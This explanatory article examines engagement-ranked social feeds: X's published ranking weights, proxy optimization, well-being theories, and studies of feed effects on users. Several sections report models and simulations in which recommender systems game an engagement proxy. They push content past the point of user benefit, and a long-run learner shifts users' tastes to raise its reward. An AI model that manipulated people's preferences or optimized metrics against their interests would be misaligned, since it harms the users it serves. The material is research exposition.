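# Engagement-optimized recommender feeds and what they show about personalized optimization for human well-being

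## What does an engagement-optimized feed do?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Social media companies use recommender systems to fill their feeds, the scrolling lists people see when they open an app. Most large feeds are engagement-optimized, which means the software predicts how much a user will engage with each item and puts the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. The older alternative, the chronological feed, lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

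A large part of humanity uses such feeds. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported in late 2025 that more than 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps each day. The number who scroll a ranked feed is somewhat lower, because the count includes WhatsApp, which is mainly for private messages. X (formerly Twitter) is much smaller. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Opens The Black Box* cites Similarweb's January 2026 estimates of 125 million daily users for X and 141.5 million for Threads, Meta's rival service. But X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so it is the easiest place to see how such a feed works.

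### From opening the app to a list of posts

Suppose a woman opens X on the train to work. Her phone sends a request, and X's servers assemble her feed on the spot. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent, AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, traces such a request from start to finish.

The servers first gather a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from the accounts she follows. Another, Phoenix, searches posts from the rest of the network. It compares a numerical representation of her, built from her long-run habits and latest actions, with representations of those posts and retrieves the promising matches. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked and posts with words she has muted.

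Next, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates the probability that she will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute its author, report it, and so on through about sixty outcomes. For a few outcomes, it estimates a quantity instead, such as the number of seconds she will spend looking at the post. The model scores each post without regard to the others in the pool.

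The servers combine these estimates into one ranking score per post and keep the 50 highest-scoring posts. Safety rules remove a few of these, and 35 reach her screen, with advertisements between them.

Then she responds or scrolls past, and the system records which. At her next request, Phoenix uses a representation that includes her recent actions, and X trains later versions of the model on the records of all users. Nobody at X writes a rule that she likes birds and dislikes football. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, stressed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023) that the models learn how to rank from past engagement, so the code, without the trained models and the data, is not enough to explain why a particular person saw a particular post.

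### The ranking score

The combining step is simple arithmetic:

score(user, post) = w₁ × p₁(user, post) + w₂ × p₂(user, post) + … + wₙ × pₙ(user, post)

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is a fixed weight for how much that action counts. Twitter, now X, published its weights in the spring of 2023. According to Narayanan, no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Engineers change the weights often, so they store them outside the released code. Twitter had already updated the published file of weights once by the time Narayanan wrote.

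Social Media Today listed Twitter's positive weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Visiting the author's profile and liking or replying to something there counted 12. Opening the conversation counted 11 if the user then replied or liked something, and 10 if they stayed for at least two minutes. Watching half of a video counted 0.005. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media tools, cites Twitter's own documentation for two negative weights: −74 for negative feedback (asking to see less, or blocking or muting the author) and −369 for a report.

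The table below shows how such weights affect two posts competing for the top of the woman's feed. One is a friend's photograph of a garden, which people like and scroll past. The other is a provocative claim about taxes, which people argue with, often drawing the author in. The probabilities are invented, and the table leaves out the smaller terms.

| Predicted action | Weight (2023) | Garden: probability | Garden: points | Taxes: probability | Taxes: points |
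|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.08 | 1.080 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.02 | 1.500 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.0005 | −0.037 | 0.01 | −0.740 |
| Report | −369 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | −0.185 |
| **Score** | | | **0.353** | | **1.695** |

The tax post scores almost five times as high as the garden post, although the woman is more than seven times as likely to like the garden one. Likes could hardly have changed this result, because even a certain like adds only 0.5 to a post's score, less than the 0.54 added by a 4% chance of a reply.

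The negative weights do affect the ranking. If the model put her chance of giving negative feedback on the tax post at 3% instead of 1%, the post would rank below the garden post. Narayanan considered this a strength of the formula because users can improve their feeds by spending a little time telling the system what they don't want. But this protects them only if they do it. If someone dislikes a post and argues with it but never presses the "not interested" button, the model only has reason to predict more replies.

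### What X has published since

In January 2026 X released code for a rebuilt system. X describes it as a transformer based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with its predictions combined using weights. Researchers told Engadget that the release offered little help in understanding how the platform works. X released much more on 13 August 2026, including the working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), gives the fullest list. A like still counts 0.5 and a repost 1. A reply has dropped to 5, the same as a quotation or a share by direct message, and following the author counts 4. Copying the link counts 20, the largest of the ordinary positive weights. Negative weights include −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting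 the post.

The weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. X added a note to the code the next day to explain this, because many readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. A weight's effect also depends on how common the action is, and reports are very rare. According to the note, as Antipov relays it, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of the average probability of a like, so on an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

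With the same invented probabilities, the new weights reverse the order of the two posts. (Antipov's list has no separate term for a reply that the author answers, so this calculation omits that row.) The garden post scores about 0.21 and the tax post about −0.11, and X squeezes posts with negative totals into a narrow band below all the others. The result shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. The woman and both posts are unchanged, but lowering three weights and dropping a fourth moves the tax post from the top of her screen to the bottom of the ranking. This doesn't show that X's feed has become calmer, because the new model's predictions may not resemble the old one's, and engineers set weights to suit the predictions they have.

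X also adjusts the score after the sum. Posts by people she doesn't follow keep three quarters of their score. X reduces the scores of further posts by the same author progressively, to as little as a quarter of their original value. It may move one post from a little-known author up to around fifteenth place, and a last step spreads out similar posts. X gives up some predicted engagement for variety here, at rates it sets.

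*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X adds 15 to its usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the change in an August 2026 post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He said the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to draw a response, because people who replied angrily were shown more of the same. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions in a study of 715 American users in autumn 2024, summarized in Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X*. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but no outside measurement supports that figure so far. He also called the change a "15x boost", which doesn't match the published code, where the reply weight for friends' posts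 is 20, four times the ordinary one. His explanation of what caused the ragebait is more credible than his claim about how much the change reduced it, because the explanation is an admission against the company's interest.

Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X did not publish the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. Outsiders also can't directly confirm that X's servers run the published code with the same weights.

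### From clicks to watch time to many signals

Companies developed these formulas in stages, mostly by finding flaws in the previous target. Early recommenders commonly ranked by the probability of a click, but people click before they know what they are getting. Suppose 20% of the people shown a video with a misleading title click on it and watch for an average of 20 seconds, while 5% of the people shown an honestly titled video click and watch for six minutes. Ranking by clicks would favor the misleading video, while ranking by expected viewing time per person shown would favor the honest one, because it averages 18 seconds and the misleading one averages 4.

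YouTube made this switch in 2012, when it began to favour videos that kept people watching over videos that got them to press play. Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice president of engineering, recalled in 2021 that views immediately fell by about 20%. YouTube accepted the drop because it considered watch time a better sign that viewers had found something valuable.

Watch time is also a flawed measure, because it favours whatever is long or hard to stop watching and doesn't distinguish an absorbed viewer from one who has fallen asleep. Later systems therefore combined several signals. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) counts ten kinds of predicted engagement in Twitter's April 2023 formula and cites a December 2021 report that TikTok's system predicted viewing time along with likes and comments.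 Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" metric likewise assigned points to different kinds of response.

In 2023 Narayanan praised Twitter for apparently leaving dwell time out of its feed ranking. Dwell time is how long a user pauses on a post while scrolling, and he argued that people pause on trashy material they would never share. The 2026 configuration includes it at a weight of 0.004 per predicted second, so about two minutes of predicted viewing count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

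### Why many signals still make one proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the thing they want. The model makes sixty predictions, some of them about whether the user will object, but the proxy is their weighted total, because only the total orders the feed. Under the 2023 weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, whatever the reply contained. Effects that have no term of their own, such as teaching the woman something or leaving her in a bad mood until lunch, change the score only so far as they show up in an action that X records and predicts.

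The company's standard method for choosing the rates is the A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of a product on live users. Engineers who want to raise the weight on replies give the new version to a random group and leave another group on the old one. After some days or weeks, they compare the groups on measures such as time spent and retention (whether people keep coming back over weeks or months). If these measures improve, they keep the change. Milli and colleagues write that platforms test their ranking algorithms this way to find the ones that keep users, and that in experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one.

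The feed involves two nested optimizations. The inner one takes a moment to pick posts with high scores for one user, using scoring rules that the outer one selects over months for how well they do on company-wide measures such as retention. Retention is arguably a better measure than any single click, since people whom the feed makes miserable may eventually leave. But it still measures behaviour, and people can return daily to something they would rather be without.

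### What is personal and what is common

Each p in the formula is a prediction about the individual user, more personal than any editor could make. The w's express the company's judgment about which actions count as success, and they are the same for everybody, apart from experimental groups and set circumstances such as a mutual follow. One person may value a good argument while another regrets every argument she gets into. If the model gives both of them an 8% chance of replying to a post, the post earns the same points from that term in both feeds.

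*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), a study of Netflix, provides the best evidence of how much the personal predictions add. Most of the researchers work for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. They used the viewing histories of two million American subscribers, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. Their statistical model treats each day as a choice of one title or none. A title's appeal on a given day is the user's taste for it, inferred from everything she has watched before, plus a bonus if Netflix recommended it to her.

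Netflix recommends titles that people were likely to watch anyway, which makes the effect of a recommendation hard to measure. To separate that effect from viewers' tastes, the researchers assumed that after accounting for the data the recommender had about a user, the remaining variation in what it showed her was effectively random. They partly checked this assumption in a separate experiment, in which they randomly raised or lowered the prominence of different categories of title and measured how viewers shifted from one title to another. The shifts their model predicted correlated with the measured shifts at 0.86.

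They then used the model to estimate engagement under other recommenders. If Netflix recommended titles at random, engagement would fall by 16%. If it showed everyone the most popular titles, which is the best a system can do without personal information, engagement would fall by 12%. With matrix factorization, the simpler personalized method Netflix used a decade earlier, it would fall by 4%. The popular-titles and matrix-factorization recommenders would also narrow the range of what people watch.

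Losing 12% of viewing would cost Netflix a lot of money, but about seven eighths of viewing would continue without personalized recommendations. Subscribers could still search, and the study left the "continue watching" row unchanged. The recommender makes a difference mostly by finding the right audience for a title. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely a user is to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Prior taste explained 51.3% of the gap, the effect of showing the title to anyone explained 6.8%, and the extra response of the particular users the system had picked explained 41.9%. Titles with a sizeable but specific following gained most.

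These estimates come from a model, not from switching the recommender off. They may also understate the effect of personalization in a social feed, where thousands of new posts arrive and the user has no other way to sort them. The estimates measure viewing. The researchers regard engagement and variety as good indicators of personalization's value to the firm, but they decline to make precise claims about its value to the viewer.

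### Preference and well-being

Judging how valuable viewing is to the viewer requires an assumption about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from what someone does. For example, someone who buys apples when pears cost the same is taken to prefer apples. Milli and colleagues describe engagement-based ranking in these terms because it treats a user's engagement with a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it. This approach is useful because behavioural data is plentiful and free to collect, and because people's actions sometimes show their tastes more accurately than their own flattering accounts do.

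A stated preference is what a person says they want. A platform can collect these by asking users whether they want to see more posts like this one, and X's code reserves the twelfth slot in the feed for an occasional survey about the feed. Answers are scarce compared with clicks, and people may give the answer that sounds respectable or misjudge what they will enjoy. But a question gives users time to reflect that they don't get while scrolling. When a person's answers and clicks disagree, neither automatically shows what they really want.

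Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 about British monetary policy, where statistical relations between money and the rest of the economy tended to break down when the authorities used them to guide policy. The same can happen to replies. On a chronological feed, a post with many replies may well be interesting. Once a feed ranks posts by predicted replies, it favors posts that draw replies for any reason, and authors who want an audience learn to write such posts. The number of replies then becomes a less reliable sign of interest.

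Both kinds of preference raise the question of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonism holds that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. On this view, a feed is good for the woman on the train if it makes her days more pleasant, counting how she feels afterward as well as while scrolling. Researchers can roughly measure this through subjective well-being, meaning people's own reports of happiness, mood or satisfaction with life. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people any pleasant experience they wanted, though none of it would be real. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel.

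Preference theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They offer the best defence of engagement ranking, because a company that gives people what they choose can say it is serving them by their own standards. The defence depends on which wants count, and few philosophers would count every passing impulse. Most versions give authority to what a person would want if well informed and thinking clearly, or to preferences about their life as a whole, and clicks are weak evidence of either. For example, the woman may want to open the app and also want to be someone who opens it less.

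Objective list theories hold that some things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, a feed could be pleasant and fit its user's considered wishes but still be bad for her because it leaves her misinformed or crowds out her friendships. It is hard to decide who should draw up the list, since a company that ranked posts by its own idea of the good could be accused of paternalism, a charge that a company counting clicks can avoid. The word "flourishing", used for a life that goes well overall, is neutral among the three theories.

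## Why might giving people what they engage with fail to give them what they want?

A company that ranks posts by engagement assumes that people mostly engage with what they want to see. Theorists have described three ways this can go wrong, any of which can occur without the others. People may do things in the moment that they would rather not do. Engagement may be a fair guide to value across ordinary posts but a bad one among the few top-ranked posts, which are the ones people see. And a feed may change its users' tastes and then satisfy wants it helped to create.

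### Inconsistent preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips before he notices. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The host may be right, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, even as he reaches into it. If the bowl had held salad, he would probably have welcomed a refill. The host can't tell these cases apart from how much the guest ate.

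Their model puts a person scrolling a feed in the guest's position. She has a reflective self, who thinks ahead, and an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen. Each post offers something to both:

- To the reflective self, a post is worth v on average while she is still interested. After each post there is a probability q that she remains interested. Otherwise she has had enough, and further posts are worth nothing to her.
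- To the impulsive self, a post is either gripping or not. The probability that it is gripping is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content.
- Every post also takes time that she could have spent on something else, worth W.

If a post is gripping, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it isn't, her reflective self gets a say, and she leaves if she has had enough. A session therefore has two stretches. She is interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each gives her a net value of v − W. She then keeps scrolling for as long as the posts happen to be gripping, which is p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of those costs her W. Adding the two stretches together gives:

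expected value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Before she opens the app, her reflective self estimates the first quantity and stays away if it is negative.

Suppose the woman on the train gets v = 2 from a post, her time is worth W = 1, and q = 0.9, so she wants about ten posts. The table shows what happens if the company makes its content more gripping and changes nothing else.

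| Moreishness (p) | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Total viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees only how many posts she views. As p goes from 0 to 0.9, that number nearly doubles while the value to her falls by 90%. If the company instead kept p at 0 and made the content interesting for longer, with q = 0.95, she would view 20 posts and get a value of 20. The two changes produce sessions of almost the same length, so both would pass an A/B test that measured session length.

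The last row of the table shows why a heavy user might suddenly delete an app. Once p passes about 0.91, a visit leaves her worse off than not visiting. She would like to read ten posts and close the app, but she knows she won't, so her choice is between a long session and none, and quitting is the sensible option. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement is exactly the level at which the user gets no net benefit from her visits.

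The posts that are hardest to scroll past are often also better. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. The value to the woman then peaks at about 14.7, when p is near 0.68 and she views about 12 posts per session. A company that maximizes engagement will keep raising p past this point, to about 0.95, where she views nearly 30 posts and the value is back to zero. Session length rises throughout, even after the value to her starts to fall.

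Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximizing engagement can go wrong even for users with no impulsive self, if it favours content that holds their interest for longer but is worth less per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value. In a poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most-viewed calculus tutorial may well be the best one, while clickbait can get many views despite having little value.

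The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so greed isn't needed to explain the failure. But calling it a failure means treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a philosophical choice. A hedonist could reply that an hour of gripping videos was a pleasant hour, whatever the viewer thinks of it afterwards. The model also assumes that users can predict how a visit will go, which makes it too optimistic for people who underestimate the pull of the feed and would keep opening it even though it left them worse off. It also leaves out habits, since the content affects users in the same way on every visit.

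In practice, people differ in what else they could be doing, and those with the best alternatives will leave first. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both the number of active users and session length, because longer sessions among fewer people are a warning sign. Retention alone can miss the problem, since with p at 0.9 the woman still opens the app every morning even though she has lost most of what it used to give her.

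Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests that ranking algorithms may favour moreish posts because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered ones. This makes them easier to predict, so a model trained on behaviour learns them best. She calls the resulting gap between predicting behaviour accurately and serving the goals behind the predictions "functional misalignment". If she is right, more data of the same kind won't close the gap, and more accurate predictions might widen it. The argument is plausible, but Lerman offers a framework and a research agenda, with no new data. Her reasoning also applies less to deliberate signals, such as pressing "not interested", than to quicker ones, such as pausing on a picture, and X's formula counts both.

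### Selecting hard on an imperfect proxy

Now suppose that people have no inner conflict and engagement is a noisy measure of what they value. How much worse off does the noise leave them?

Suppose a feed fills its top slot from 1,000 candidate posts. We measure each post's ranking score and its true value to the user in standard deviations (SD) from the average post. We assume the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line plus noise. If their correlation is r, a post with a score of u has an expected true value of r × u.

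The next step is to find how high the best score will be. For the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the formula given by Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, reduces to

expected maximum = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of draws that fall below x. The essayist Gwern notes that this has no exact solution, so people compute it numerically. For n = 1,000 it comes to 3.24. The top post's expected true value is therefore about 3.24r.

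With a correlation of 0.5, the top post will be about 1.6 SD better than average. With a correlation of only 0.2, it will still be 0.65 SD better. A larger pool helps slowly, since the expected top score among a million posts is only about 4.9 SD. On these assumptions, ranking by a poor proxy is disappointing, because the top post's expected value is only its score multiplied by the correlation r, but it does no harm unless the correlation is negative. This is a good argument for engagement ranking, and merely pointing out that engagement is an imperfect measure doesn't answer it.

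The argument relies on the bell curves, though. Human heights roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Book sales have a "heavy-tailed" distribution, in which a few titles sell thousands of times as many copies as a typical one. Replies to posts look more like book sales, since most posts get few and an occasional quarrel gets thousands.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a proxy as true value plus an error and select only the items whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of value and extreme errors are sufficiently rare, the average true value of the selected items keeps growing as the threshold rises, provided that value has no ceiling. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than value, that average falls back to the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises,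 because an extreme proxy score then almost always comes from an extreme error.

Suppose 99% of posts have scores equal to their true value, and the other 1% are provocations whose scores overstate their value by between 10 and 100 SD. A pool of 1,000 posts contains about ten provocations, and one of them will almost certainly rank first. Their errors vary so much that the top post is usually the one with the largest error, regardless of its true value. The correlation between score and value across the pool is about 0.16, so the bell-curve formula predicts a gain of 0.53 SD, but the actual gain is about 0.1 SD.

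The problem gets worse if the provocations are also bad posts. If they are worth 1 SD less than other posts on average, the top post will be about 0.9 SD worse than a random one. Yet score and value still have a positive correlation of about 0.08 across the pool. An analyst who checked only that correlation would conclude that engagement goes along slightly with value, and would miss that the top post is worse than a random one.

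It is an open question whether real feeds are like this. Kwa and colleagues studied the training of language models, and the two scoring models they tested looked mostly thin-tailed. Their threshold theorems assume that errors are independent of value, which they concede doesn't seem to hold in practice. They also point out that the extreme result can't occur if the proxy has an upper limit. Much of X's formula has such a limit, because a predicted probability can't exceed one, but scores can still be very high. Under the 2023 weights, a post that was certain to draw a reply that the post's author answered would have earned 75 points from that term alone, over 200 times the garden photograph's total.

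### Leaving out things people care about

Even a proxy that measures some valuable things perfectly can fail if it leaves out others that compete with them for screen space and time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case, with a content feed as its example. The designers want to maximize the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers optimize only revenue and engagement quality.

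Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the feed starts chronological or random, with high diversity and well-being. The table illustrates the consequences using invented starting values.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

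Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and gives up a little of each for large gains in revenue and engagement quality. Past the halfway point, each further gain is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost, and the feed ends up worse than it began, even though the proxy rises throughout. A company that checked total value early on would correctly conclude that its metric was working, but that conclusion would later become false.

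Their general theorem gives a worse result than the example. Under two conditions, maximizing any fixed proxy that omits at least one thing people care about will eventually push total value below any given level, no matter how cleverly the included goods are chosen. The first condition is that some omitted good can fall very low. The second is that resources are limited in such a way that pushing any one good far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and a fixed budget of attention are typically enough to meet the second condition.

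The theorem applies to a fixed proxy and describes what eventually happens as it is optimized. No feed has been optimized to its mathematical limit, and the theorem can't be used to work out how close any feed is to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the problem. One is to stop the optimizer from affecting the omitted goods, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to keep changing the proxy so that it always covers whatever people currently care about most. They prove that this leads to steady improvement if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with the people revising its goal. X's cut in the weight of replies looks like this kind of revision, though someone had to notice the ragebait first.

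### Changing the user

People learn to like things partly by being exposed to them. A company that measures engagement over months can therefore increase it by changing users' tastes, as well as by catering to the tastes they already have.

Suppose a user likes local history, which has few good videos, and could come to like football, which has thousands. An algorithm that picks the best video for right now will show her local history, but one that maximizes her total viewing over a year may do better by showing her football until she prefers it, even if nobody intended to change her tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues observe that ordinary engagement metrics neither reward nor penalize a change in preferences. A system that completely replaced a user's tastes would therefore score well as long as she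 stayed engaged.

They tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users engaged highly with items that pointed the same way. Their preferences shifted gradually towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their tastes. Users chose more predictably at certain places on the circle, so the recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences lay there, but all of them started elsewhere.

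Carroll and colleagues then trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over the whole interaction, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a cumulative reward). They scored the chosen items by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed with a feed of random items. The last column shows a third recommender, trained on all three scores at once.

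| Items judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run, trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got about 30% more engagement than the short-run one, but what it showed users was worthless by their original tastes. The short-run recommender also changed users' tastes, but less. Training on all three scores reduced engagement somewhat and did far better on the other two.

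This shows little more than that the incentive exists. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setup so that a long-run system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may lack this property. It is also unclear which row of the table should count. Someone who comes to love jazz through a music app would score badly by her starting preferences, but few people would call her harmed. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system that froze everyone's tastes would also be bad. They treat the two extra scores as a cautious way to flag changes that deserve a closer look.

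This incentive may affect X's feed even though its scoring step covers only a user's next actions. If one version of a feed leaves its users with tastes that are easier to serve, that version may win an A/B test on retention without any part of the algorithm planning ahead. How often this happens is unknown.

Tastes can also shift when the recommender has no long-run objective. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) summarizes for a general audience a 2021 paper on this possibility by four researchers at Facebook. Their central assumption is that people come to like recommended items a little more if the items already suit them, and a little less if they don't. The recommender adjusts to this change, and the person's tastes drift further. The researchers found that without outside intervention, this process doesn't reach a point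 where preferences stop changing, even if the drift is mild. A slight initial liking for one category leads to a feed increasingly filled with that category. In their simulations, the effect was weaker when the recommender chose more randomly instead of sticking closely to its top-scoring items.

The assumption already contains much of this conclusion. As Bhagat and colleagues describe the model, nothing in it pulls people back, whereas real people get bored and are influenced by their friends and jobs. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, gives another reason for caution. Automated audits that blindly follow recommendations end up at increasingly partisan or conspiratorial content, but studies of real users suggest that people mostly reach it by other routes, such as links from other websites. The paper's explanation, supported by a simulation,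 is that most people don't find this content worthwhile and decline it when it comes up, so the recommender shows them less of it. The feedback loop can therefore weaken an interest as well as strengthen one.

The Facebook researchers also ran a live experiment on a large video recommender, described in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021). They selected users who were consistently seeing many videos with borderline nudity, meaning videos that came close to breaking the rules without doing so, and ranked such videos lower for them. Exposure to these videos fell, and overall engagement rose by up to 2%.

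The rise in engagement is surprising because these users had a record of watching such videos, so a system that learns from behaviour had reason to keep supplying them. Removing some of them increased total engagement, which means the ranking had been doing badly by the company's own standard as well. This counts against the idea that protecting users must always reduce engagement. It is weak evidence for drift, however, because the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed. The result would look the same if these users had never much liked the videos and had clicked on them by reflex. The researchers describe the outcome as a positive effect on the user experience, but they report engagement, and whether engagement reflects what users want is the question here.

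### What would have to be measured

Each of these theories depends on a quantity that has to be measured. For inconsistent preferences, it is p, the chance that a post keeps someone going past the point where she would rather stop. The selection effect depends on how often extreme scores reflect extreme errors, and the effect of omitted goods depends on how far a company has already optimized its metric. The effect of changing tastes depends on how fast the feed shifts them compared with everything else that shapes what people like. The effects could be tiny in real feeds, or large in some and absent in others.

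Asking users would help with several of these. If the woman says she wanted ten posts and the log shows fourteen, the four extra posts imply a p of 0.8 in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. The model also predicts that if the pull of the content outlasts people's interest in it (p greater than q), longer sessions should leave them less satisfied beyond some length, while if interest outlasts the pull, longer sessions should eventually leave them more satisfied. A company could detect errors at the top of the ranking by asking people to rate individual posts and comparing the top-ranked ones with a random sample from the same pool.

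Surveys are least useful for detecting changed tastes. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the long-run recommender best satisfied the preferences its users had at the time, so they would presumably have said they were happy with their feeds. To detect the change, a researcher would have to record people's tastes at the start, randomly assign them to different feeds, and compare the groups months later, as experimenters have begun to do with users of X.

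## Do people approve of what the feed chooses for them?

The simplest way to find out whether people want what a feed picks is to ask them. Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their algorithmic feed while covering the screen so that nobody read them early. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked what each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made the participant feel, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also asked about the tweet's leaning, its hostility towards the other side, and how the participant felt about each side after reading it.

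Someone who follows angry accounts will find angry tweets in both sets, so a difference between the sets comes from the algorithm's choices. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.1 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
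| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers want tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers want tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

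Milli and colleagues predicted that the algorithm's picks would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because a company that tests for retention should end up with a feed people enjoy. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. This was the only one of the researchers' five main predictions that failed.

The last two rows bear most directly on approval. Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall. If ratings for both feeds followed bell curves, a gap of 0.06 SD would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm outscored a random chronological one only about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, users preferred the chronological ones by a wider margin, so the algorithm's advantage was probably somewhat larger for nonpolitical tweets.

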